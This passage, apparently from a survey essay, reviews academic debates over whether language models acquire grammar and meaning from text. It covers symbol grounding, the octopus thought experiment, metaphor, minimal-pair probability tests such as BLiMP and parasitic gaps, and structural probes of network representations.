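Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) argue in *The False Promise of ChatGPT* that language models only describe and predict, so a model that passed tests of grammar would not satisfy them at any scale. In their example, "The apple will fall if I open my hand" is a prediction, while an explanation adds why the apple falls and what would have happened without gravity. They also argue that models learn humanly impossible languages as easily as possible ones, whereas a theory of human language has to explain why people can't.

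Evidence for such limits comes partly from brain imaging. Moro and others taught volunteers invented rules, some based on phrases and some on counting words. Broca's area, which is important for language, responded selectively to the phrase-based rules. Futrell and Mahowald note that in one of these studies people learned the word-counting rules about as accurately as the phrase-based ones. Researchers also disagree about whether models learn both kinds equally well.

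Katzir draws further evidence from what languages have in common. Whether a sentence with a word like "every" or "most" is true depends only on the things named by the noun that follows, so you can check "most boys smoke" by looking only at boys. No known language has a word "gleeb" such that "gleeb boys smoke" means that there are more boys than smokers. The meaning isn't strange, since the verb "outnumber" expresses it. An innate restriction on learners would explain the absence of such a word, whereas it would be unexplained if learners could acquire "gleeb" as easily as "most".

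He also objects to what training rewards. On the account of science he favours, the best theory H of some data D is the one that minimizes

$$|H| + |D:H|$$

where |H| is the length of the theory when written out and |D:H| is the length of the data once you have the theory. Next-word training minimizes only the second term, which is the loss in another guise. Katzir's example is a set of seven strings: aabbbccddd, abbcdd, abcd, aaaabccccd, aabbccdd, aaabbbbbcccddddd and aaabcccd. In each there are as many a's as c's and as many b's as d's. Here is a rough count in bits for three theories of these strings. The lengths of the first and third theories are guesses, and the count leaves out the cost of marking where strings end.

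| Theory | Length of theory | Length of data given theory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any sequence of a, b, c and d | 10 | 124 | 134 |
| One of these seven strings, listed | 124 | 20 | 144 |
| Matching numbers of a's and c's, and of b's and d's | 40 | 31 | 71 |

The 124 bits are two for each of 62 letters. The 20 bits pick one string out of seven, seven times. The 31 bits spell out only the two numbers behind each string, at n bits for the number n. The list has the shortest data term, although it captures no pattern. Once the length of the theory is added, the real pattern has clearly the shortest total. When Katzir asked GPT-4 to continue the series, it added e's and did not keep the matching letter counts equal.

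This argument has a gap, because training can favour simplicity even when the formula has no term for it. Futrell and Mahowald use this to explain why enormous networks don't just memorize their data. But Katzir's group has evidence that the formula matters, at least for small artificial patterns. Networks they trained on the full sum, which includes a term for simplicity, found perfect solutions where ordinary training did not.

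Katzir's last structural objection is that models don't separate knowledge of a language from the ability to use it. People stumble over "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died", but they often work it out with more time, so they already had the knowledge they needed. GPT-3.5 did no better on a similar sentence when told to think longer. This contrast is weaker now, because developers train models to reason at length before answering, and the extra time often helps.

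A test score would hardly answer this view. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) add, in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, that one can't even score a model without a theory of what people know. Deriving the facts about "gleeb" and Ross's rule from a learner without linguistic biases would be evidence against Katzir's version. Bolhuis and colleagues go further, writing that a model "in its current probabilistic form" can never be a model of language, a claim that no behaviour could disprove. Futrell and Mahowald reply to the argument behind that claim that a system trained on strings needn't represent only strings, but they agree that models don't replace linguistic theory. The demand for explanation is therefore mostly an objection to Piantadosi, and to Ambridge and Blything.

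The same criticism can be made of generative linguistics. In *Is it the end of (generative) linguistics as we know it?*, Chesi (2026), a generative linguist himself, argues that linguists working in Minimalism, Chomsky's programme since the 1990s, still apply its basic operations to data inconsistently. Onea, Kobayashi and Wurmbrand (2026) reply that Chesi cites too narrow a range of work, and that much of the disagreement comes from comparing models built for different purposes.

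### Models as stand-ins for a theory

Katzir's lecture compares treating a language model as a theory of language to treating a biplane as a theory of how birds fly. But you might still learn something about flight from a biplane, and Ziv, Lan, Chemla and Katzir propose a similar use for language models. The model would serve as a proxy for a linguistically neutral theory of human learners, one in which they have no special equipment for grammar.

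A neutral theory implies, for example, that a child can learn from ordinary speech where not to use "wanna". Nobody can test this directly on a child, but researchers can train a model on a comparable body of text and check whether it learns the restriction. Success would make the neutral theory more plausible, and failure would make it less so. The same method can test whether a neutral learner finds patterns that occur in the world's languages easier to learn than patterns that don't.

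The inference from a model to the neutral theory is weak whether the model succeeds or fails. A model may fail because of a quirk of its training that the neutral theory doesn't share, or succeed only because it was trained on a thousand times too much text. Ziv and colleagues conclude that models so far do not support the neutral view. Katzir's main complaint is that those who use models this way haven't said which theory the model stands in for, which makes it hard to say which differences between a model and a child matter.

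## The view that meaning needs experience of the world

Other critics can accept everything Futrell and Mahowald say about syntax. A model that had learned every rule of English grammar from text, including the ones Katzir doubts it can learn, could tell which strings of words are sentences and still have no connection between the word "coconut" and coconuts. These critics think that sentences get their meaning from such connections, and that text doesn't contain them.

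### Words that lead only to other words

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols could have meanings of their own and not just the meanings that people read into them. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where each definition leads only to more Chinese words. The task is hard but not hopeless for someone who already speaks another language, since cryptologists have deciphered ancient scripts by relying on their first language and their knowledge of the world. Harnad thinks it is impossible for someone with no first language, who would have nothing to rely on, and that a program working only on symbols faces the same task.

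A dictionary might have only four entries: "hot" means "not cold", "cold" means "not hot", "warm" means "somewhat hot" and "chilly" means "somewhat cold". A reader who knows none of these words could go back and forth between "hot" and "cold" forever without learning what either means. But someone who has burned a finger and learned to call that feeling "hot" can work out the other three.

So Harnad claims only that some words need their own experience. He and his co-workers looked for the smallest set of words that could define all the others in a real dictionary, and found that about 1,000 are enough. There are many such sets, just as either "hot" or "cold" would do above. In the 1990 paper, someone who can recognize horses and stripes could identify a zebra at first sight from the description "horse with stripes". The basic words get their meaning from the senses, as people learn which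 visible features separate horses from mules and attach a name to each.

Harnad (1990) was arguing against the rule-based AI of the time, and he thought neural networks were good candidates for learning the features that connect symbols to things. But a text-only language model is a neural network whose input consists entirely of symbols. *Language Writ Large* (Harnad, 2024), a long exchange with GPT-4, compares it to someone trying to learn a language from a dictionary alone. A definition helps people who already know the words in it. On this view, the model knows none of them, so it can't acquire meanings from definitions either. It can still explain things to people, as a dictionary does.

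Harnad applies the objection to words that stand for things, such as nouns and verbs. He exempts words like "if", because rules can fully describe how they are used, and this largely leaves syntax out of the dispute. He also tells GPT-4 that it is quite capable of explaining the connotations of words, which in his view have almost nothing to do with grounding. The metaphor "Her lawyer is a shark" depends mostly on connotations, so a model could explain it perfectly and Harnad would still deny that the model's word "shark" was connected to sharks. His standard for grounding is a robot that can deal with the things it talks about as well as a person can.

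### The octopus on the telegraph cable

The computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), argue that a system trained only on form can't learn meaning. By form they mean anything observable about language, such as marks or sounds. They define meaning as a relation

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

where E is the set of expressions and I the set of communicative intents, the things speakers want to achieve. One pair in M might join "Open the window!" to a speaker's wish that the listener open a particular window. To understand an expression is to recover the intent behind it. They illustrate the argument with a story:

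1. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and chat by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns to predict B's replies. It has never seen a coconut and couldn't pick one out from other objects.
2. The octopus cuts the cable and replies in B's place. A may notice nothing, because small talk only has to be coherent.
3. A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus answers "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did. A may accept this, but only because A supplies the meaning.
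4. A bear chases A, who has a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has no idea what A means and can't help. The bear eats A before A can notice the deception.

The story combines a prediction about behaviour with a claim that follows almost directly from the definition of meaning. If meaning pairs expressions with something outside language, then training data made up only of expressions contain no pairs to learn from, however large the data are. Bender and Koller compare this to training a model on Java programs without showing it a program running. They concede that real collections of code include tests that list inputs with the expected outputs, which provide partial grounding for a learner equipped to recognize them.

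Ordinary text can also put a request next to its result, as in a novel that contains the sentence "'Open the window,' she said, and he got up and opened it". Bender and Koller could reply that the result is only more words. Their argument therefore depends on the premise that the other half of such a pair cannot itself be made of words.

The prediction that the octopus would eventually give itself away has fared badly. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear emergency, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!", but *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) pointed out that later models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. Unlike the octopus, which has only overheard two people, a model has read a great deal about rope, bears and catapults. The models' success doesn't refute the claim about meaning, but it makes the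 claim much harder to test. If an octopus could always answer well and still mean nothing by its words, no conversation could reveal that.

Bender and Koller also cite research on children. Infants learning English picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from brief sessions with a speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it. This support is weaker than it seems, because television shows pictures along with words. The findings therefore suggest that children need interaction, not just something to see. The infants were also learning sounds, which count as form under Bender and Koller's definition.

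### Whether a model trained on text can refer to things

Piantadosi and Hill think meaning lies mostly in how concepts relate to each other, so they reject the premise that it requires a link to the world. The philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that premise but argue that a text-trained model can have such a link.

They begin by separating five things that people call grounding, which link a word to the thing it refers to, to sensations and movements, to other words, to an understanding shared by two speakers, or to a store of facts. In their view, only the link to the thing itself solves Harnad's problem. A mental image of a dog is itself a representation, so something still has to make it an image of a dog. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a model trained to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. This model would link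 the word "dog" to barking and fur, but like a language model, it would have learned only from records of other people's contact with the world. If the lack of direct contact rules out reference for a language model, it rules it out for this model too.

One account, based on philosophical theories of how brain states come to be about things, sets two conditions for reference. The first is that a state must carry information about the thing through some causal chain, as smoke carries information about fire. The chain can be long. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because they learned of it from others. Text could put a model at the end of a similar chain.

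The system must also have acquired the state because the state carries that information. This condition makes error possible. Smoke can't misrepresent fire, but brain cells that evolved to detect edges misrepresent the scene if they respond when there is no edge.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think models meet this condition most clearly through the training that follows text prediction. When people rate answers for truthfulness, training favours internal states that help produce true answers, and a false answer counts as a failure. This is a good argument about chatbots, but it does little to show that text is enough, because the ratings come from people who can check the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière make only a tentative case for base models in their 2026 summary of the published paper. They think it is most plausible in closed domains such as board games, where a model trained to predict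 moves may develop states that track the pieces because tracking them helps it predict.

They also report that text-trained models arrange colour words internally much as colours themselves are arranged. They don't base their case on this, because one can find a structural match between almost any two sets of things.

Critics of Coelho Mollo and Millière disagree about where their argument fails. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that reference is the right notion but considers the problem unsolved. One reader commented on the summary that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that models understand anything, only that the models' states can be about things. Another reader, Wojciech Kryszak, raised a harder objection by comparing models to a simple industrial controller, which people also tune until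 it works. If such a controller can refer to temperature, then reference requires little, and a model could have it without understanding a single metaphor.

### Why figurative language is the hard case

People who think text is enough often point to abstract words like "justice", which are common. In *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*, the psychologist Sean Trott cites an estimate by Lupyan and Winter that a five-word utterance has a 73% chance of containing a word as abstract as "idea". If text alone can teach these words, the objection that meaning needs experience of the world applies to only part of the vocabulary.

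Conceptual metaphor theory extends the objection to abstract words. The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson proposed in 1980 that people understand abstract matters (the target) through more concrete ones (the source), often through bodily experience. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025) explain in *Metaphor and Large Language Models* that Lakoff and Johnson distinguish this mapping in the mind from the expressions that put it into words. For example, the expression "She devoured the novel" reflects a mapping that treats taking in ideas as eating.

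| Mapping | Source | Target | Expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time as space | Something coming toward you | A future event | "Christmas is fast approaching" |
| Time as space | Something you have passed | A past event | "The worst is behind us" |
| Ideas as food | Eating hungrily | Reading eagerly | "She devoured the novel" |
| Ideas as food | Swallowing | Believing | "I can't swallow that claim" |
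| Ideas as food | Digesting | Coming to understand | "I'm still digesting the report" |

A mapping also lets people draw conclusions. Suppose someone announces that Wednesday's meeting has moved forward two days. If you picture the meeting coming toward you, forward means closer to you, so the meeting is now on Monday. If you picture yourself moving toward the meeting, forward means further ahead, so it is now on Friday. The food mapping also helps readers understand sentences they have never seen before. In "She cut the theory into small pieces for the first-years", readers can tell that she made the theory easier to take in without replacing it, because cutting up a child's dinner makes it easier to eat without changing what the food is.

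Trott describes a strong version of the theory, in which people understand time with the same brain systems that they use for space. If that version is right, a learner with no experience of space or movement can't understand time as people do, and the objection applies to "time" and "idea" as well as "coconut". Such a learner should still handle expressions it has read many times, but it should have trouble with new ones that depend on something everyone with a body knows and few people write down. It should have the most trouble with those that depend on taste, touch and movement.

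That prediction also assumes that there is no other way to understand these ideas. Trott finds considerable evidence that people simulate sensations and movements when they understand language, but less convincing evidence that they have to. The theory also has gaps, since words like "fun" and "chance" don't fit any obvious mapping. People blind from birth judge which colours are similar much as sighted people do, so people can evidently gain some sensory knowledge without having the relevant sense.

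On the rival view, a learner can find conventional mappings, such as the one between warmth and friendliness, in how people use words. A model can better predict words like "approaching" after "Christmas is fast" if it treats holidays somewhat like things that move. Lakoff and Johnson found their mappings in much the same way, by collecting everyday expressions.

Differences between languages also support this prediction. English and Dutch speakers call musical notes high or low, while Farsi speakers call them thin or thick. They all have the same kind of body, so bodily experience alone can't determine which mapping a child learns. It may explain why both come naturally, but children have to learn from the people around them which one their language uses.

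Trott also describes a 2018 study of a model that could use images from Google as well as text. The model matched people's similarity judgments best when it relied mainly on images for concrete words and on text for abstract ones. This favours the rival prediction, though pictures are only a small part of bodily experience.

So both sides expect a text-trained model to do well on conventional metaphors, and new ones are the better test. Even with new metaphors, not every mistake is due to the lack of a body. *Probing Semantic Alignment, Lexical Invariance, and Syntactic Influence in LLM Metaphor Processing* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "The computer is a turtle". Turtles are slow and live a long time, and both facts are easy to find in text. A model that took the sentence to mean that the computer would last for decades would have misjudged which fact was relevant, and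 touching a turtle wouldn't have prevented that mistake.

### Being good at language and being good at thinking

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023), by Mahowald and colleagues, takes a position between the critics and those who think text is enough. It distinguishes formal competence, which is getting the form of language right, from functional competence, which is using language to achieve things in the world. Functional competence draws on other abilities, such as reasoning, keeping track of a situation and working out what other people intend. Mahowald and colleagues argue that models trained on word prediction have become very good at the formal side, but that their functional competence is less consistent and often requires more than word prediction.

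They base the distinction partly on evidence from the brain. A network of areas supports language but not logical or social reasoning. Some people with aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, can still solve logic puzzles, compose music and reason about what others are thinking. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (*The Quo Vadis*, 2023) objects that separate mechanisms in adults don't show that the two abilities develop separately, and that language may shape thought in ways that tests of people with aphasia don't detect. The brain evidence doesn't show how a language model is organized. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) notes that nobody has explicitly built such a division into these models.

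This division resembles Bender and Koller's split between form and meaning, but it counts word meanings as form, so some meaning can be learned from text. The limit on learning the rest is also practical, since other kinds of training might teach what prediction doesn't.

Some figurative language belongs on the formal side of this division and some on the functional side. An idiom like "kick the bucket" is formal because it works much like a long word with its own meaning. "Devour" in the sense of reading eagerly is also formal, since dictionaries list that sense. Working out whether someone in a barn really kicked a bucket is functional because it takes knowledge of the situation, as does interpreting most new figures of speech. Bender and Koller borrow an example from the psychologist Herbert Clark, "The photographer asked me to do a Napoleon for the camera". To understand it, a listener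 has to remember the portraits of Napoleon with a hand inside his coat and guess what a photographer would want.

This account also predicts, as conceptual metaphor theory does, that a base model should know idioms and stock metaphors better than it interprets new ones. The accounts differ on what would close the gap. If the model lacks reasoning and an understanding of situations, more training in those should help with new metaphors of every kind. If it lacks a body, that training should help with metaphors about turtles and computers but leave a gap on metaphors of taste, touch and movement.

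## What word probabilities show about a model's grammar

Harnad, Bender and Koller can grant that a model has learned English grammar, but Piantadosi and Katzir disagree about whether one has. Asking a base model whether a sentence is grammatical often doesn't work, but the model assigns every sentence a probability, the product of each word's probability given the words before it. Katzir correctly objects that a sentence's probability is different from its grammaticality. Researchers try to get around this by comparing the probabilities of sentences that are as similar as possible.

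### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one respect, one grammatical and the other not. In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) credit Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg with applying such pairs to language models. Linzen et al. (2016) tested recurrent networks on verbs separated from their subjects by other nouns. After "The keys to the cabinet", a network passes if it gives "are" a higher probability than "is".

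Other researchers extended the comparison to more constructions, and in 2020 Warstadt and colleagues published BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs. It has 67 sets of 1,000 English sentence pairs generated from templates, and each set covers one grammatical contrast. White and Arase rebuilt BLiMP with rare words.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, ran six open base models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on BLiMP. The models gave the grammatical sentence the higher average probability per token in 75% to 79% of pairs. White and Arase's base models did only slightly better, although some of them are much larger. The overall figure hides large differences between constructions. (Only the first pair in this table comes from BLiMP. The others are invented examples of the same contrasts.)

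| Contrast | Grammatical | Ungrammatical | Range for the six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| "-self" words | The cats licked themselves | The cats licked itself | 98–99% |
| Determiner and noun | She washed these cups | She washed these cup | 91–93% |
| Subject and verb | The sister of the pilots sings | The sister of the pilots sing | 79–88% |
| Question word and gap | I know what Bill fixed | I know that Bill fixed | 67–78% |
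| "Ever" and similar words | Nobody has ever left | Somebody has ever left | 67–72% |
| Islands | Who did Ann call before visiting Tom? | Who did Ann call Tom before visiting? | 64–72% |

The lower scores are puzzling because models rarely make such mistakes in their own writing. A model that gets a third of the island pairs wrong may not have learned the rule, or the comparison may also measure something besides knowledge of the rule.

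### What goes into a sentence's probability

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, give a formal account of why such comparisons can work and when they go wrong. They treat each sentence in a body of text as somebody's attempt to put a message into words, usually correctly and now and then with a slip. The probability of a string of words s is then a sum over every message m that could lie behind it, and over whether the writer expressed that message grammatically (g = 1) or with an error (g = 0):

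$$P(s)=\sum_{m}\sum_{g\in\{0,1\}}P(s\mid m,g)\,P(g\mid m)\,P(m)$$

P(m) is the probability that someone wants to express the message m. P(g|m) is the probability that they express it with or without a grammatical error, where g records which. P(s|m,g) is the probability that they produce the string s, given the message and whether there was an error. Hu and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that each message has exactly one grammatical string, so "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" count as two messages. They also assume that a writer who makes an error produces a string close to the correct one, and that two errors are much rarer than one.

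One example combines "the" or "a" with "moon" or "moons" and "emerge" or "emerges" to make eight strings. Three are grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". But GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge". People write far more often about one moon than about several, and this affects the probabilities more than the agreement error does.

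Here is an invented example of how this happens even when every writer knows the rules. Suppose that in a billion sentences, writers mean to write "the moon emerges" 1,000 times, "a moon emerges" 50 times and "the moons emerge" once. Suppose also that they make any particular one-word slip once in 100 attempts, and any particular pair of slips once in 10,000.

| String | Occurrences as the correct form | Occurrences through slips | Total |
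|---|---|---|---|
| The moon emerges | 1,000 | 0.5 | about 1,000 |
| The moon emerge | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| The moons emerge | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| The moons emerges | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A model that predicted this text perfectly would give the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" nine times the probability of "The moons emerge". It is more sensible to compare sentences that express the same message. "The moon emerges" is 100 times as probable as "The moon emerge", and that ratio does reflect the agreement rule.

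The last row shows that changing a single word isn't always enough. "The moons emerge" and "The moons emerges" form a minimal pair, but the ungrammatical sentence is nine times as common because a single slip in the far likelier "The moon emerges" produces it. Hu and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the sentences in a pair aren't close to other grammatical sentences with much more probable messages, but real test items don't always meet this condition. The same numbers also explain how models can write well but still score badly on these tests. About 98% of the moon sentences in this imaginary text are grammatical, so a model that sampled from it would rarely make a mistake, although some ungrammatical strings are more probable than some grammatical ones.

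This may be part of the reason for the low island scores. The two island questions in the table above contain the same words, but their messages differ because the first is about whom Ann called and the second is about whom she visited. This explanation would fit the largely positive results of the island-focused studies that Yang and colleagues review.

### Three predictions

Under these assumptions the long sum shrinks to two approximations, one for a grammatical string s with message m and one for its ungrammatical partner s′:

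$$\log P(s)\approx \log P(m)$$

$$\log P(s')\approx \log P(m)+\log \varepsilon+\log A$$

Here ε is the chance of an error. A is treated as a constant, and it depends on how many errors are possible and how likely the neighbouring messages are. Hu and colleagues derive three predictions:

1. Both lines contain log P(m), so across many minimal pairs the two probabilities should rise and fall together.
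2. Subtracting one line from the other cancels the message and leaves the cost of the error. The gap between the two probabilities should therefore be larger where people find the error worse.
3. If the sentences aren't paired, the message doesn't cancel. Grammatical and ungrammatical sentences should then overlap heavily in probability.

The first two relationships should also weaken as the sentences in a pair differ more in meaning. Hu and colleagues tested these predictions on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, using two base models for each language.

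The first prediction held for both languages, and the correlation generally weakened as the sentences in a pair became less alike in meaning. This is not strong evidence that a model has learned grammar, because the two sentences in a pair share most of their words, and a model that only knew how common each word is would produce a similar correlation.

The second, more demanding prediction is that the gap between a model's probabilities for two paired sentences grows with the gap between people's ratings of them. This held for English sentences from articles in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and Chinese sentences from a syntax textbook, all of which people had rated on a seven-point scale. As expected, the relationship was weaker for English pairs that were less alike in meaning. The Chinese pairs showed no clear sign of this weakening, though there were only 213 of them.

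To test the third prediction, Hu and colleagues pooled the English sentences and measured how often a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation would give 1. None of the five scoring methods they tried got above 0.75, including some that correct for sentence length and word frequency. On matched pairs, though, the same models were right about 80% of the time. The models included both GPT-2 and Llama 3 70B, which has more than 500 times as many parameters.

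The framework predicts poor separation, but a model with no grammar would show it too. The third result therefore removes an objection to the models but adds no evidence that they know the rules. That evidence comes from the pairs and from the agreement with human ratings.

### Asking the model, or drawing a line

Some linguists reject the paired method. In 2023 Dentella, Günther and Leivada asked three language models whether sentences were grammatical, as one would ask a person, and reported low accuracy, unstable answers and a bias toward "yes". Leivada and her co-workers later argued that people can judge a sentence without seeing an ungrammatical version of it, so a model that needs the comparison differs from people. They say that if probability reflected grammaticality, grammatical sentences should fall above some threshold and ungrammatical ones below it.

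Hu and Levy argued in 2023 that asking a model "Is this sentence grammatical?" tests more than its grammar, because the model also needs to know what "grammatical" means and how to answer a question. Hu and colleagues describe a hypothetical model trained on text in which the word "grammatical" never appears. It would know just as much about sentence structure but couldn't answer the question.

No threshold on raw probability can separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Each added word multiplies a sentence's probability by a number below one, and grammatical sentences have no maximum length. So for any ungrammatical sentence, such as "The moon emerge", there are infinitely many grammatical ones with a lower probability. Averaging over sentence length removes this problem, but the result still depends on how likely the message is, as well as on grammar. "He went to the store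 herself" is ungrammatical and "Cordelia went to the store herself" is grammatical, but the first may still score higher because people write "he" far more often than "Cordelia".

This rules out the threshold as a test of whether a model has a grammar, but it doesn't answer Leivada's comparison with people. A speaker can hear one sentence and know that something is wrong with it, and nothing in the sentence's probability corresponds to that knowledge. If a model has that knowledge, it must be somewhere else in the network. Wang and colleagues looked for it by training a small classifier on the models' internal activations. The classifier scored a random grammatical sentence from BLiMP above a random ungrammatical one 71% to 79% of the time, compared with 58% to 61% for probability. Explaining what such a classifier detects requires studying the inside of the network.

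Hu and colleagues also write that asking systematically underestimates what models know. That was fair for the models of 2023, but it no longer holds in general. White and Arase's three large base models did better on the direct question than on sentence probability. (White and Arase still compared the sentences in pairs, so they didn't meet the demand for isolated judgments either.)

Linguists have published thousands of example sentences with their judgments, so a model that answers direct questions about grammar correctly may be repeating what it read. A model may also choose correctly between paired sentences because a surface cue happens to favour the right one. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, cite findings that clearly inadequate models can pass current benchmarks of minimal pairs. Failures are ambiguous too,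 since a model may fail a question because it misunderstood the task, or prefer the wrong sentence in a pair because its message is more likely. The best evidence comes from success on pairs where word order and frequency favour the wrong sentence. A model could pass "The keys to the cabinet" just by preferring a common word, but to pass with rare nouns and several distractors, it has to keep track of the subject somehow.

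### Two constructions that models missed

Wilcox, Futrell and Levy used word probabilities to test whether networks link question words to gaps. In "I know who you talked with yesterday", "who" belongs in the empty place after "with", a link linguists call a filler-gap dependency. The sentence becomes ungrammatical if another word fills the gap ("I know who you talked with Mary yesterday") or if there is no question word to fill it ("I know that you talked with yesterday"). The researchers found that several networks follow this pattern and also expect no gap inside islands, the parts of a sentence that such a link normally can't reach into. They concluded that a learner without a built-in grammar can acquire these rules from text.

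Lan and colleagues reply that those were the easy cases. They tested seven models on two constructions in which a second gap rescues a gap that would otherwise be ungrammatical:

- **Parasitic gaps.** In "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon", there is a gap after "to", inside the subject, which is an island. The gap after "annoy" makes it acceptable. If "you" fills that second gap, the sentence becomes ungrammatical.
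- **Across-the-board movement.** This is the rule that Katzir took from Ross, about gaps in clauses joined by "and". "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy soon" obeys it, and putting "you" after "annoy" breaks it.

The test measures surprisal, which is the training loss for a single word, at the first word where the two versions differ. After "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy", a model should assign lower surprisal to "soon" than to "you". Lan and colleagues counted any difference in that direction as a success. They varied the words to produce 8,064 sets of sentences for parasitic gaps and 6,624 for across-the-board movement.

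GPT-3 scored highest, with 40.9% on parasitic gaps and 71.6% on across-the-board movement. No other model scored above 18.1% on the first or 30.1% on the second. Scores that far below 50% mean these models usually gave the ungrammatical word the higher probability.

However, "you" is a very common word, and a model might favour it after "annoy" whatever came earlier. Lan and colleagues therefore added a second, easier criterion, which tests whether "who" shifts the model toward a gap. Suppose that after the "who" sentence, "you" has a surprisal of 3 bits and "soon" has 8, so "you" leads by 5. After "I know that John's talking to Mary is going to annoy", where "you" is correct, suppose "you" has 3 bits and "soon" has 11, so "you" leads by 8. The model fails the first criterion because it favours "you" after the "who" sentence, but it passes the second because "who" cut the lead from 8 bits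 to 5.

GPT-2 passed 68.8% of the parasitic-gap items by this second criterion, compared with 5.6% by the first. Only GPT-3 and GPT-J, another large model, did convincingly well. Lan and colleagues estimate that GPT-3's training text amounts to about 10,000 years of listening for a child, so even a clear success would be weak evidence about children. They also acknowledge that a model could pass the second criterion with a surface cue, by making "soon" more likely and "you" less likely anywhere after "who".

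These sentences seem to be hard for the network partly because they are so rare. Lan and colleagues took a network trained on Wikipedia and retrained it on the same text plus 200 template sentences for each construction. By the second criterion, its score rose from 14.4% to 65.5% on parasitic gaps and from 56.7% to 97.2% on across-the-board movement. By the first criterion, its score on parasitic gaps rose only from 1.3% to 5.3%. So the network could learn more of the pattern than it had learned from ordinary text, but the added sentences closely resembled the test sentences, so a surface cue may explain some of the gain.

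The test sentences are also a problem. Pistotti, Brown and Witbrock (2025), in *Evaluating The Impact of Stimulus Quality in Investigations of LLM Language Performance*, point out that "John's talking to" can also mean "John is talking to", which makes the sentence ungrammatical for a different reason. Removing these items from Lan and colleagues' set barely helped GPT-2, which went from 5.6% to 7.0% by the first criterion. Pistotti and colleagues then had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write cleaner sentences such as "I know who the story about is likely to amuse soon". On these, GPT-2 reached 60% by the first criterion and 80% by the second. But there were only ten sets of sentences, so 60% means six successes, where the old rate would give at most one. By the usual statistical standard, the 80% is a real effect, but the 60% isn't distinguishable from failure. The result casts doubt on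 Lan and colleagues' lowest figures but doesn't show that GPT-2 has learned the rule.

Later models do much better when researchers ask them to rate sentences. Johnsen (2025), in *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models*, had GPT-4 and a tuned Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters rate sentences from 1 to 5. GPT-4's ratings matched the expected judgments on all the English parasitic gaps and on 83% of the English across-the-board items, but on only 29% of the Norwegian ones. Llama did similarly. We would expect this gap between the languages if the models learned the pattern from examples and had seen far fewer of them in Norwegian, though some of the Norwegian test sentences were also odd in meaning.

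The perfect English score is limited evidence of grammatical knowledge. Johnsen used 80 sets of sentences for three constructions in two languages, so each percentage is based on few items. Many of the errors are blatant, as in "Which book did John read it and Mary review?" Johnsen's description of the method lists "Which organization did you donate money to because you believed in it?" as ungrammatical, but the results correctly treat such sentences as generally well formed. Both models had also been instruction-tuned, so their ratings can't be attributed to text prediction alone.

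A better test of these two constructions would use several hundred sentences without Pistotti and colleagues' ambiguities, in English and in languages with less text, and would collect native speakers' ratings of the same sentences. If current base models gave the gap the higher probability about as reliably as speakers accept it, learning to predict a large amount of text would be enough to learn these rules too, and Katzir's argument would depend on how much text a child gets. If the models still favoured "you" where speakers reject it, his examples would continue to support his argument. Answering Leivada's objection would require a score from a base model that separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences one at a time as well as speakers do, regardless of length or odd meaning.

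## Whether models represent sentence structure internally

A model that gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet" may still be relying on a surface cue. Probabilities alone often can't rule this out, so researchers also look inside the network. Each layer turns every word into a vector, a list of numbers that also reflects the surrounding words. Researchers have studied whether these vectors contain the structure of the sentence, and whether the model uses that structure to make predictions.

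### Reading a tree out of a network

Linguists often draw a sentence as a tree in which each word links to the word it depends on. In "Dogs she owns bark", "Dogs" links to "bark" as its subject, "owns" links to "Dogs" because it tells us which dogs, and "she" links to "owns". The distance between two words in the tree is the number of links between them, so "Dogs" and "bark" are only one link apart even though they are the first and last words, while the neighbours "owns" and "bark" are two links apart.

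Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for these distances inside ELMo and BERT, two leading networks of the time. They used a probe, a small mapping trained to read a property out of a model's activations (the numbers in its vectors). Their probe is a matrix B that transforms each word's vector h. The squared distance between two transformed vectors should then match the distance between the two words in the tree:

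$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2=\big(B(h_i-h_j)\big)^{\top}\big(B(h_i-h_j)\big)$$

Training changes only B, not the network. It brings the squared distances as close as possible to the tree distances in a large collection of sentences that linguists have parsed.

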